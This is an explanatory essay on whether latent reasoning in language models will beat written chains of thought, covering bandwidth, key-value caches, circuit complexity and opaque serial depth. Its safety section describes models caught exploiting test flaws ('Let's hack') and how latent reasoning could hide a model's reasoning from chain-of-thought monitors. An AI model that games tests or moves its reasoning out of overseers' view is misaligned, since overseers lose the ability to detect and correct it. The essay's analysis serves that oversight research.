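# Will latent reasoning outperform reasoning in text? The arguments from bandwidth and serial depth

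## What is claimed when people say latent reasoning will win?

Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning that a language model carries out in its internal numbers, without writing it down. Today's leading models mostly reason in text. Before answering a hard question, they write out their working, sometimes for many pages, and use it as notes for the steps that follow. Many researchers expect models that use latent reasoning to become more capable than models that reason in text. They expect this because of two features of how a language model produces words.

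### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

The first step is a lookup: each token in the text so far has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for it. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector at every position in the text, partly by drawing on earlier positions through a mechanism that researchers call attention. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. When the last layer has finished, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns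 the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, with $h_t$ for the last hidden state at position $t$ and $W$ for the matrix,

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t).$$

A forward pass is one run through the layers, from embeddings to probabilities. The system then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The new token's embedding becomes the input at the next position, and the computation starts again from the bottom layer.

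Information can travel from one position to the next through the sampled token or through the key-value cache, which stores vectors from earlier positions at every layer. Layer 10 at the new position can read what layer 10 stored for the earlier positions and pass the result up to layer 11. The cache never carries information down to a lower layer, so layer 40's results can reach layer 1 only through the sampled token, which is produced at the top of the stack and fed back in at the bottom.

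Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human-written text. Post-training is everything after that, mainly fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a reward.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer. Without one, a model asked for 17 × 24 has to reach 408 in a single forward pass. With one, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two. Researchers first prompted models to write these chains. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) recounts that chains of thought became the norm once developers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, which encouraged models to generate effective chains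 of their own.

### Three ways to reason without words

The most direct alternative is to reason without converting each step into a token. Hao's team at Meta built Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which has a language mode and a latent mode. In latent mode, instead of sampling a token, the model uses its last hidden state, unchanged, as the input at the next position, where an embedding would normally go. This vector is called a continuous thought. A marker after the question opens latent mode, a second marker closes it after a set number of thoughts, and the model then writes text as usual. The team trained the model by starting with written chains of thought and replacing one more step with continuous thoughts at each stage. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) describes a similar but more flexible system, in which the model writes an ordinary chain of thought, emits a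 marker to enter latent mode, runs a block of hidden-state steps, and returns to text.

Looped transformers sample a token at each position like other transformers, but do more computation first. A team under Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland built one with eight layers, which Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* explains in plain terms. The first two and last two layers run once, while the middle four form a block that the model can repeat as often as it needs. If the block runs 25 times, the model applies 104 layers in sequence (2 + 25 × 4 + 2). It stops looping when the hidden states no longer change much from one round to the next. The loop passes a full vector from a later layer back to an earlier one, but only within one position.

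Soft tokens are a compromise between a word and a vector. An ordinary model draws one token and takes its embedding as the next input. A soft-token model instead takes the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, which *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) defines as $\sum_i p_i e_i$. If the model assigns 60% to "add" and 40% to "subtract", the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "subtract". A multiplexed token is a variant in which the model draws several tokens and combines their embeddings into one input. According to *SofT-GRPO* (2025), soft tokens let the model explore several lines of reasoning at once instead of committing early to one. An existing model can also take these blends without further training, because they lie in the region its own embeddings enclose. However, *Soft Thinking* (2025), which proposed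 the method, acknowledges that models have never seen such blends in training and that long chains of them can become unstable or collapse.

All three designs write the final answer in text, but only the looped transformer also writes its intermediate reasoning in text, with more hidden computation behind each word. Continuous thoughts can't be read directly, though multiplying them by the vocabulary matrix shows which words they most resemble. Soft tokens look like a borderline case, since anyone can print the candidate words with their weights. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the safety group Redwood Research, does not count them as text. It gives two reasons: the model never saw sums of embeddings in pretraining, and a blend of plausible next words does not mean the same as a single next word. The paper does count ordinary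 sampled tokens as text, even when reinforcement learning has made the chain hard to follow.

However, a model that writes text does not have to do all its reasoning in that text. Sheffield and colleagues also discuss "full-bandwidth transformers", which can write tokens and pass a hidden state forward alongside them. A design can combine looping with carrying a state forward. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) treats these as separate axes, with a vertical axis for the depth of computation at each position and a horizontal axis for the state that persists between positions. Coconut is on the horizontal axis, but only during its latent phase. Once it begins to write, it moves from one position to the next as a standard transformer does.

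### The argument from bandwidth and serial depth

The best-known version of the claim is in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain adds "neuralese recurrence and memory" to its model's written scratchpad in March 2027. Neuralese is an informal name for long stretches of latent reasoning, and the memory is a bank of vectors that replaces written notes. *AI 2027* compares a present-day model to a person with short-term memory loss who must keep writing thoughts down to know what is going on a few minutes later.

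The comparison rests on two technical arguments. The argument from serial depth is that, as described above, later layers can pass information back to earlier layers only through tokens, so a chain of reasoning with more consecutive steps than the model has layers must go through text at some point. The argument from bandwidth is that a token is one choice from a list, while the hidden state behind it consists of thousands of numbers. By the scenario's estimate, feeding back the hidden state could transmit over 1,000 times more information.

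The comparison to memory loss overstates the handicap, as the technical passage in *AI 2027* itself shows. Later positions in a transformer can still access earlier hidden states through attention. The transformer only lacks a way to send information from later layers back to earlier ones, except through the text it generates.

The two arguments also support different designs. The bandwidth argument supports continuous thoughts and soft tokens, which carry more information from one pass through the layers to the next. They don't add passes, since ten continuous thoughts take ten passes, just as ten written tokens do. The serial depth argument supports looping, which adds consecutive steps before each token but doesn't increase the information the token carries. Someone convinced by only one of the arguments has reason to expect the designs it supports to do well, but no particular reason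 to expect that of the others.

An earlier form of the bandwidth argument appears in *QNRs* (2021), a report by Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It proposes quasilinguistic neural representations, a language for machines in which embeddings replace words and graphs replace syntax. In a short companion, *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) reasoned that embeddings can designate anything words can, and more. Graphs can likewise represent any structure that syntax can, and more, so the combination can be "strictly more expressive" than natural language. His later post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, described human text as tokens that represent "mouth sounds". *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay that collects the case for and against, presents Drexler's point alongside the *AI 2027* estimate. On this view,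 it would be strange if the best language for a machine that can use rich vectors were a record of human mouth noises.

Drexler's view only partly supports neuralese, though. He wrote that bare sequences of vectors, which are what Coconut produces, are not a good model for a machine language. He wanted graphs with distinct, reusable parts, and he expected these to be easier to interpret than the neural networks of the day. He also separated two claims that later versions of the argument tend to merge. The first, that vectors can express more than words, follows almost from the definitions. He noted that the second, that vectors would strongly outperform words in practice, was a stronger claim and needed a much wider discussion.

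*AI 2027* is similarly cautious about practice. Its authors knew of no leading company that had put the idea into a frontier model by the spring of 2025. They guessed that this was because the performance gain was small compared with the inefficiency it brought to training. They forecast that this tradeoff would look much better by April 2027, with better techniques and a larger share of training devoted to post-training. They also thought other outcomes were possible, including that the first AI systems to automate AI research would still think in mostly faithful English. Their claim was therefore about how the performance gain compares with the training inefficiency, and how that would change, as well as how much information vectors can hold.

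### Three meanings of "win"

People who say that latent reasoning will win may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

They may mean that a latent reasoner would solve more problems than a text reasoner trained with the same amount of compute. *AI 2027* conceded that text was ahead on this comparison. The comparison also decides what a company builds, because a design that needs several times the compute to reach the same level must have some other advantage to make up for it.

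A second meaning is higher accuracy for the same compute or delay when the finished model answers questions. Papers in this field often report the number of tokens, which can be misleading. A continuous thought takes about as much compute as a token, because each requires a full forward pass, and a token from a looped model takes more compute than an ordinary one. Fewer steps may also come with lower accuracy. On elementary mathematics problems, according to Quanta Magazine, Coconut used about a third as many tokens as its text-based rival and got fewer answers right. We can't tell which method is better from that result without knowing how accurate the rival would have been with a third of its tokens.

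*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares the delay and memory use of a model that repeats a single block $T$ times with those of a model that has $N$ layers and writes $T$ tokens of reasoning. Each token must pass through all the layers and wait for the token before it, so the text model's delay grows with $T \times N$, while the looped model's delay grows only with $T$. The text model's cache holds the question plus all $T$ tokens at every layer, whereas the loop discards each round's stored vectors, so its memory use does not grow with $T$. These calculations are correct, but they assume that both models take the same number of steps. If the loop needs $N$ rounds to make as much progress as one written token, the saving in delay disappears. Only measured accuracy can show how many rounds are equivalent to one token.

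The last meaning is a higher ceiling, where the ceiling is the best an approach could do with unlimited resources. Zhu and colleagues mean this when they say the field aims to "raise the performance ceiling" by freeing models from a finite vocabulary. *13 Arguments* says that a model with flexible hidden computation can do everything a transformer does with a chain of thought, and can also use long hidden chains whenever those are more efficient. The first half of this claim is true if the latent model can still write, but it shows only that the ceiling is at least as high. The second half is about efficiency, which is the previous meaning. This kind of ceiling also describes what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may not find any setting close to that one.

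### Why readable reasoning is worth something

Whether latent reasoning wins matters for safety as well as engineering, because people can read a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that this gives developers a rare chance to catch misbehaviour before it does harm. An automated monitor can read the text and flag a plan to cheat or sabotage, and models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have written such things as "Let's hack". Monitoring can work because a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks, and pretraining on human text inclines it to use words in their usual sense. The paper acknowledges that the record can be incomplete, since a model can do some of its reasoning in its activations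 and leave it out of the text. It warns that latent designs might remove even this partial view, because a model that can reason at length in hidden states may not need to verbalise anything. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), an article prompted by a report that OpenAI had used looping in its Astra model, explains that the pressure to adopt such designs would come from competition. The strength of that pressure depends on how latent reasoning wins. Every company would be tempted to give up readable reasoning for better answers at the same price, but none would do so for a higher ceiling that was too expensive to reach.

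## How much information does a sampled token throw away?

*AI 2027* estimates that a hidden state could carry over 1,000 times more information than a token. This estimate comes from comparing storage sizes. A choice among 100,000 equally likely tokens conveys log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Many models use a 16-bit format for each number in a hidden state, so a hidden state of 8,192 numbers takes up 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, about 7,900 times as much as the token.

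Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, make the same comparison for whole chains of reasoning. A chain of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ carries at most $N \log_2 |\mathcal{V}|$ bits. A latent chain of $T$ steps, with $g$ vectors of $d$ numbers at each step, carries at most $T g d B_{\text{eff}}$ bits, where $B_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of reliable bits in each number. They add that grammar and meaning keep real text well below the first limit, and that hidden states may carry noise and accidental correlations as well as useful information. The figure of 7,900 leaves out both effects. It is calculated with all tokens equally likely and $B_{\text{eff}}$ set to 16, which would require a network to write and read back every bit of its state reliably.

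### What a token carries

A model that is nearly sure of its next token conveys little by writing it. As Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) note in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, the exact limit is the entropy of the distribution that the model samples from:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

If the model gives "add" a probability of 90% and "subtract" 10%, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits.

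Most tokens in a reasoning trace are more predictable than that. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy at more than a million tokens generated by the open reasoning model Qwen3-8B on problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% exceeded 0.672. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in this field, 0.672 is 0.97 bits, so four tokens in five carried less than one bit. A smaller measurement in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) had a similar result, with the most predictable 60% of tokens contributing almost nothing to the total entropy.

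*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) reports that R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 0.81 bits of entropy per token on elementary mathematics problems and 0.65 on competition problems (converted from nats). This small model was trained on reasoning traces written by DeepSeek's R1. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model without that training, averaged 0.13 on the elementary problems. The reasoning model's average was about a twentieth of the maximum its vocabulary allows.

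The few uncertain tokens matter a good deal. In the traces that Wang and colleagues studied, they were mostly words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could change direction. The predictable tokens finished words or mathematical expressions. When the team used only the most uncertain fifth of tokens for reinforcement learning, the 8B model did about as well as when it trained on all of them, and two larger models did better. Connecting words also help predict what follows. Papamichalis and Ruane calculated that, for R1-Distill, the choice of connective gives 1.16 bits of information about the next substantive token.

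Correcting only the token figure strengthens the bandwidth argument. If a token carries 0.81 bits, the 8,192-number state takes up about 160,000 times as many bits in raw storage.

However, entropy measures how undecided the model was when it wrote the token, not how useful the token is to the next forward pass. Suppose a model has worked out that 17 × 24 is 408 and is almost certain of it. Writing "408" then has almost no entropy, but it gives the bottom layers of the next pass a number that they could not have computed. By the same measure, the hidden state would carry no information at all, because anyone with the model and the text so far can recompute it exactly. Both channels should instead be judged by how much information a reader with limited computation can get from them.

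Figures from Papamichalis and Ruane suggest that the information a token carries depends heavily on the model reading it. On the same kind of written solutions to elementary problems, the average entropy was 4.2 bits per token for GPT-2, 2.7 for the somewhat stronger Pythia-1.4B and 0.7 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The comparison is rough because these models split text into tokens differently. Still, the bottom layers of a large model are in some ways like a weak model, since they process the new token before the layers above do. A token probably gives them more information than the whole model's entropy suggests, though well below 17 bits in ordinary prose.

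### What a vector can hold

The storage figure for the vector needs a larger correction. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a single vector can hold. They froze a language model, placed one trainable vector in front of a passage, and adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model could predict the passage from it. They repeated this with longer passages to find the longest one for which the model still got 99% of the tokens right.

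For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the limit was 1,568 tokens for text from books and 792 for random words. The limit is higher for books because the model can predict part of any ordinary text on its own, so the vector has to supply less information. To separate the vector's contribution from the model's own predictions, the team measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed, which was about 4,870 for books and 4,540 for random words. The vector's capacity is therefore a roughly fixed number of bits, and the number of tokens it holds depends on how predictable they are.

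Each of Llama-3.1-8B's vectors has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits of raw storage, of which the model could use about 7%. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, $B_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1.2 here instead of 16. Smaller models could use fewer bits, about 2,120 for Llama-3.2-1B and about 400 for Pythia-160M.

In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the 99% criterion. The original test gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. When the model had to generate the passage by itself, average accuracy dropped to about 40%, because the remaining errors tended to occur on the first or second token and everything after them went wrong. The team therefore added one token at a time and moved on only when recall was perfect. Llama-3.1-8B still held 1,438 tokens on average, and the vector removed about 4,390 bits of uncertainty, so the capacity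 is real, though slightly smaller than first reported.

However, a model may be able to recite a passage from a vector without being able to reason with its content. Tarasov and colleagues placed each crammed vector in front of the passage it encoded and asked the model questions about that passage. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing gives 25%. On a broader test that required a written answer, it fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm. When they prevented the early layers from attending to the vector, accuracy on HellaSwag recovered, but the model could no longer recite the passage. They conclude that these vectors force the model to produce particular words and do not store the passage in a form it can reason with.

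Their experiments with shortened models show that a model needs more layers to unpack a denser vector, which is a further problem for feeding such vectors back. With only its first layer, briefly retrained, Llama-3.1-8B could recover 97 tokens from a vector. It recovered 184 with two layers, 400 with four, and 1,438 with all 32. A model that receives a dense vector at its first layer would presumably have to use part of the next pass to decode it, leaving fewer layers to take the reasoning further.

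Writing such a vector is harder still. Both teams had to search for each one with repeated gradient steps, whereas a reasoning model has a single forward pass. According to Kuratov and colleagues, networks trained in the normal way to compress text into vectors can usually store no more than about ten tokens per vector without loss. Tarasov and colleagues looked for a common code by restricting the vectors for 50 passages to one shared set of 256 directions. On SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, the vectors held about 742 tokens each. When they used the same directions for 50 new passages, capacity fell to 8.7 tokens, or 36 bits.

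Some evidence is more favourable to latent reasoning. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) got frozen models to produce hundreds of correct tokens in one forward pass from two trained vectors, so a model doesn't need a long series of passes to read a dense code. Gozeten's team also trained tiny models that write their own vectors. The models had to put a plus or minus sign in front of each of four numbers to make the total as small as possible without being negative. There are 16 combinations of signs, and each vector had to hold a blend of the running totals for all of them. With 16-dimensional vectors, blending the combinations and following a single one both gave about 55% accuracy. With 32 dimensions, blending reached 99% and following a single combination reached 85%. Given enough width, a network can learn to pack several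 alternatives into a vector and use them. But Gozeten and colleagues supplied the correct blend for every step during training, which is possible for a puzzle with 16 combinations and much harder for open-ended reasoning.

### What the key-value cache keeps

The strongest objection to the bandwidth argument is that later positions can still read most of the model's earlier work from the key-value cache.

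In a model with four layers, each layer computes its cache entry at a given position from the vector it receives, so layer 4's entry at position 1 is made from the output of layer 3. Only layer 4 can read that entry at later positions, because each layer looks up only its own entries. The output of layer 4 is not cached, so it can affect later positions only through the token that the system samples from it.

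| Produced at position 1 | Lowest layer that can read it at later positions | Layers that can still work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | Layer 1 | 4 |
| Output of layer 1 | Layer 2 | 3 |
| Output of layer 2 | Layer 3 | 2 |
| Output of layer 3 | Layer 4 | 1 |
| Output of layer 4 | None | 0 |

Adding positions does not get around this. Layer 2 at position 2 can read what layer 1 produced at position 1, layer 3 at position 3 can build on that result, and layer 4 at position 4 can build on the next. The route ends there, at the last layer, however long the text is, because every step between positions also goes up a layer. The essay *information flow in transformers* describes this as a tradeoff in which the more processing a value has had, the later in a forward pass other positions can first read it.

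Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, stores about 136 kilobytes per token in its key-value cache, while one of its hidden states takes up about 5 kilobytes. A model that reasons in text therefore keeps far more information about each earlier position than the word it wrote there. The one vector the cache lacks is the output of the top layer. Coconut feeds that vector back in at the bottom of the stack, where all the layers can work on it.

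The token bottleneck therefore restricts further processing of finished results much more than it restricts memory. Suppose a 32-layer model works out 408 at layer 30. Later positions can look the number up from layer 31 onwards, which may be enough to repeat it or compare it with another number. To use 408 in a calculation that needs twenty more layers, the model has to write it down. The bottleneck does no harm in this case, because the number fits into a token or two.

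### Do finished results need a wide channel?

A defender of the bandwidth argument can accept all this and reply that many finished results contain more than a single number. After studying a chess position, the upper layers might represent several promising moves, the main objection to each, and a rough sense of which is best. If the next token is "knight", the bottom layers of the next pass receive only that word of the result. The rest is in the cache, but only the upper layers can reach it. To make full use of the result, the model would need a channel from the upper layers back to the bottom ones, wide enough to carry all of it.

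An experiment in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) supports this reply. The paper describes the Feedback Transformer, in which every layer can read a memory made from all the layers at earlier positions. It outperformed an ordinary transformer. A version whose memory held only the top layer's output did nearly as well, and did better than one in which each layer could read only its own level and those below. Most of the benefit therefore came from access to finished results. The experiment predates written chains of thought in large language models, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain from this memory if it could also write its results down.

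It is also unclear which layer's output is best to feed back. *TransformerFAM* (2024) proposes feedback between intermediate layers because the top three layers concentrate on producing the output and may represent things quite differently from the layers below. But the Feedback Transformer succeeded with a memory that only feeds back the top layer. One possible explanation is that it was trained with feedback in place, so its top layer could adapt to being read. Training a model only to predict tokens doesn't encourage its top layer to store anything beyond what that prediction needs. *Bottlenecked Transformers* instead periodically rewrites the entries already in the cache, so the model can process old results further while still writing ordinary tokens.

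Some of the information a token leaves out may also not be useful. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* mentions the possibility that tokens already divide the space of hidden states into the categories that matter. It adds that early layers may work better if they can specialise in words instead of having to process everything the previous pass produced. If so, a wider channel would mostly carry information that the next pass has to filter out.

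The main counter-reply is that a model can write more tokens, because it doesn't lose a late result after writing one word about it. In the four-layer example, layer 4 can still read layer 3's output at position 1 from positions 2, 3, 4 and so on, so the model can describe another part of it each time. In the chess example, the model could list the moves and the objection to each in perhaps forty tokens, and the bottom layers would then have all of it to work from. Besides copying, each of the forty passes can check or extend what the earlier ones produced. A designer could shorten the list by letting the model write several tokens at each step, as multiplexed tokens do.

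But writing a result out in forty tokens takes forty passes, while a vector might deliver the same content in one. The model must also be able to put the result into words, which is easy for equations and named moves but harder for something like a vague sense that a position is dangerous, spread over thousands of numbers. Finding out whether a model loses much by leaving such things unsaid would take experiments, because capacity figures don't measure it.

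If the narrow token channel were holding models back, we might expect reinforcement learning to make them pack more into each token, since they leave much of the vocabulary's capacity unused. Wang and colleagues saw little sign of this when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. About 87% of the positions where the model was most uncertain were the same before and after training, and the predictable tokens stayed predictable. I would not put much weight on this indirect evidence, because entropy misses results that the model is sure of, and a model that starts from human prose may never come across a denser way of writing. But it does suggest that ordinary training does little to push models to use more of the channel's capacity.

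### How many tokens match one vector?

The answer ranges from thousands of tokens' worth of information to about ten, depending on how the vector gets its contents. Only the first three figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| How the vector gets its contents | Tokens it holds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raw storage, 4,096 numbers at 16 bits | about 3,900 | arithmetic |
| Gradient search, book text, perfect recall | 1,438 | Tarasov and colleagues |
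| Gradient search, random words, 99% accuracy | 792 | Kuratov and colleagues |
| Trained compression networks, various models | about 10 | Kuratov and colleagues |
| New text in a shared code, SmolLM2-1.7B | 8.7 | Tarasov and colleagues |

A comparison in bits depends equally on how many bits we assume each token carries. The 4,870 bits that gradient search fitted into one vector equal about 290 tokens if each token is chosen freely from the whole vocabulary, but about 6,000 tokens at R1-Distill's average of 0.81 bits per token. If the 8,192-number state from the opening example also held 1.2 bits per number, it would match about 590 freely chosen tokens instead of 7,900.

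The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to a model that must write its vectors in a single pass. But they come from models that had to preserve exact wording, which reasoning doesn't require, and from networks not trained to reason in vectors. A latent reasoner with better training might therefore do much more than ten tokens' worth of work with each vector. It would still rarely need to send the whole state, because the upper layers can already read most of it from the cache. Each step saves the tokens a text model would need to write out the part that the lower layers must work on again. That is one or two tokens for an intermediate sum and perhaps forty for the chess position.

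## How much more serial computation does latent reasoning allow?

The second argument for latent reasoning is about serial depth, the number of steps a computation must take in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Serial depth matters because adding processors doesn't speed up every problem.

### Why some problems need steps in sequence

A million numbered boxes each hold a slip of paper with the number of another box. A person starts at box 7, follows the slips from box to box, and has to report where they are after 1,024 moves. The obvious method takes 1,024 lookups in a row, because the person doesn't know which box to open next until they have read the current slip.

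A million helpers could finish much sooner. Each helper stands at one box, reads the number on its slip, looks in the box with that number, and copies the number found there onto their own slip. Now every slip points two moves ahead. After a second round every slip points four moves ahead, and after ten rounds, 1,024 moves ahead. The helpers do about ten million lookups instead of 1,024, but only ten rounds have to happen in sequence.

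This trick needs a helper for every place the chain could visit. A computer program also moves from one state to the next, but a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Nobody knows a general way to find a program's state after a million steps in far fewer than a million rounds. Planning when actions have uncertain results is probably similar, since widely believed conjectures imply that shallow circuits can't solve it (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*).

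Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained small transformers on a version of the box problem. The models had to hop backwards through a sequence of 256 letters, with each letter determining where the next hop landed. On chains of 32 hops, accuracy was 49% with one layer, 73% with three and 99.6% with six, compared with at least 25% from guessing. The six-layer model therefore didn't need a layer for every hop. It may have learned something like the helpers' trick, which covers 32 hops in five rounds.

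### What a fixed stack of layers can compute

Complexity theorists describe such limits precisely by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results.

The most important class is TC0, the set of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. In terms of the boxes, TC0 allows a very large number of helpers but a fixed number of rounds.

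A transformer that answers without writing any reasoning can solve only problems in TC0, if the number of bits it uses for each value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit of fixed depth. These circuits need majority gates because attention averages over many positions. Since the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has fixed depth.

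*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists problems that probably lie outside this class. They include solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links, and tracking a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed list of states that changes state with each symbol it reads.

These limits are only probable because they depend on unproved conjectures. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody has ruled out that TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

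The limits also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they may not affect a model on a real question. If each round of the helpers' trick took two layers, a 96-layer model could in principle follow a chain of 2⁴⁸ moves, far longer than any text it will read. Depth is a more serious constraint on problems without such a shortcut.

### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a chain of thought removes the limit if it is long enough. In their proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step, recording what the machine wrote and which way its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position. It then uses attention to find the last time the head was there and reads what the machine wrote at that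 step.

If $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ stands for the problems that a transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens about an input of length $n$, their result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

The left side means $t(n)$ tokens are enough for anything a Turing machine can do in $t(n)$ steps. The right side means they are not enough for anything that needs much more than $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps. The table combines this result with others from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

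| Tokens written about an input of length $n$ | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About $n$ | Any finite-state machine, among others |
| Up to some power of $n$ | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The constructions behind the last three rows use idealised transformers. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that averages only over the highest-scoring positions and a slightly more general form of the normalisation that real models use. They prove that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. They also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

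Still, these results show that passing through text doesn't limit how long a chain of reasoning can be, contrary to a common reading of the serial depth argument. *AI 2027* is right that a chain longer than the stack of layers must pass through text at some point. But a 96-layer model applies 96,000 layers in sequence whether it writes 1,000 tokens or produces 1,000 continuous thoughts.

Looping adds depth for each token. If a 96-layer model runs all its layers four times before each token, it applies 384 layers per token. But each token then takes about four times as long, so the model writes 250 tokens in the time an ordinary model takes to write 1,000, and both apply 96,000 layers in total. Because consecutive operations take time whether or not they produce text, latent reasoning can reduce delay only if it gets more useful work out of each step, for instance by skipping tokens that merely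 complete a sentence or by following several lines of reasoning at once.

### How much depth is hidden between readable steps

Two models with the same total depth can differ greatly in how much of it people can follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth to measure this. They treat a model's whole run as one circuit and mark the points where people can read the contents, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked point.

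Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition takes the shallowest one whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the model's parameters. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could make any computation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so researchers calculate an upper bound from a known circuit. Each gate combines at most two numbers, so adding $k$ numbers takes about $\log_2 k$ levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this method to calculate upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

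The version by Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research defines readable points more specifically. The model must have learned from pretraining to produce human-understandable material there, its designers must not have added new kinds of output, and they must not have changed the model to treat its tokens as another type of data. These rules exclude continuous thoughts and soft tokens. None of them depends on how legible the written reasoning is, so developers can calculate the measure before they train a model.

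For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives a rough formula:

$$\text{depth} \approx \text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 \text{width} \rceil + \lceil \log_2 \text{context} \rceil + 17\right).$$

Width is the number of values in a hidden state, context is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from adding long lists of numbers. Each layer has three sums over the width and one over an inner layer four times as wide, which together give a depth of $4\lceil \log_2 \text{width} \rceil + 2$. Attention adds a sum over the context and another over about 128 numbers, the second of which takes seven levels. Eight smaller operations bring the constant to 17.

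For a model with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 96 × (4 × 14 + 17 + 17) = 96 × 90 = 8,640. The table compares three designs built from this model, each run for 1,000 steps.

| Design | Longest hidden stretch | Total depth over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written tokens | 8,640 | 8.64 million |
| Written tokens, all layers run four times | 34,560 | 34.56 million |
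| Continuous thoughts | 8.64 million | 8.64 million |

Replacing the tokens with continuous thoughts makes the longest hidden stretch of serial computation 1,000 times longer but leaves the total unchanged. High opaque serial depth therefore suggests that people might be unable to read much of the model's reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the model can reason for longer.

The absolute figures depend on what counts as one operation. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Redwood's detailed count is 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen's, because Redwood allows each gate to do more. A coarser count of about five operations per layer would give 480, 1,920 and 480,000 for the longest hidden stretches in the table. The ratios between designs stay the same, but figures can be meaningfully compared only if they were counted the same way.

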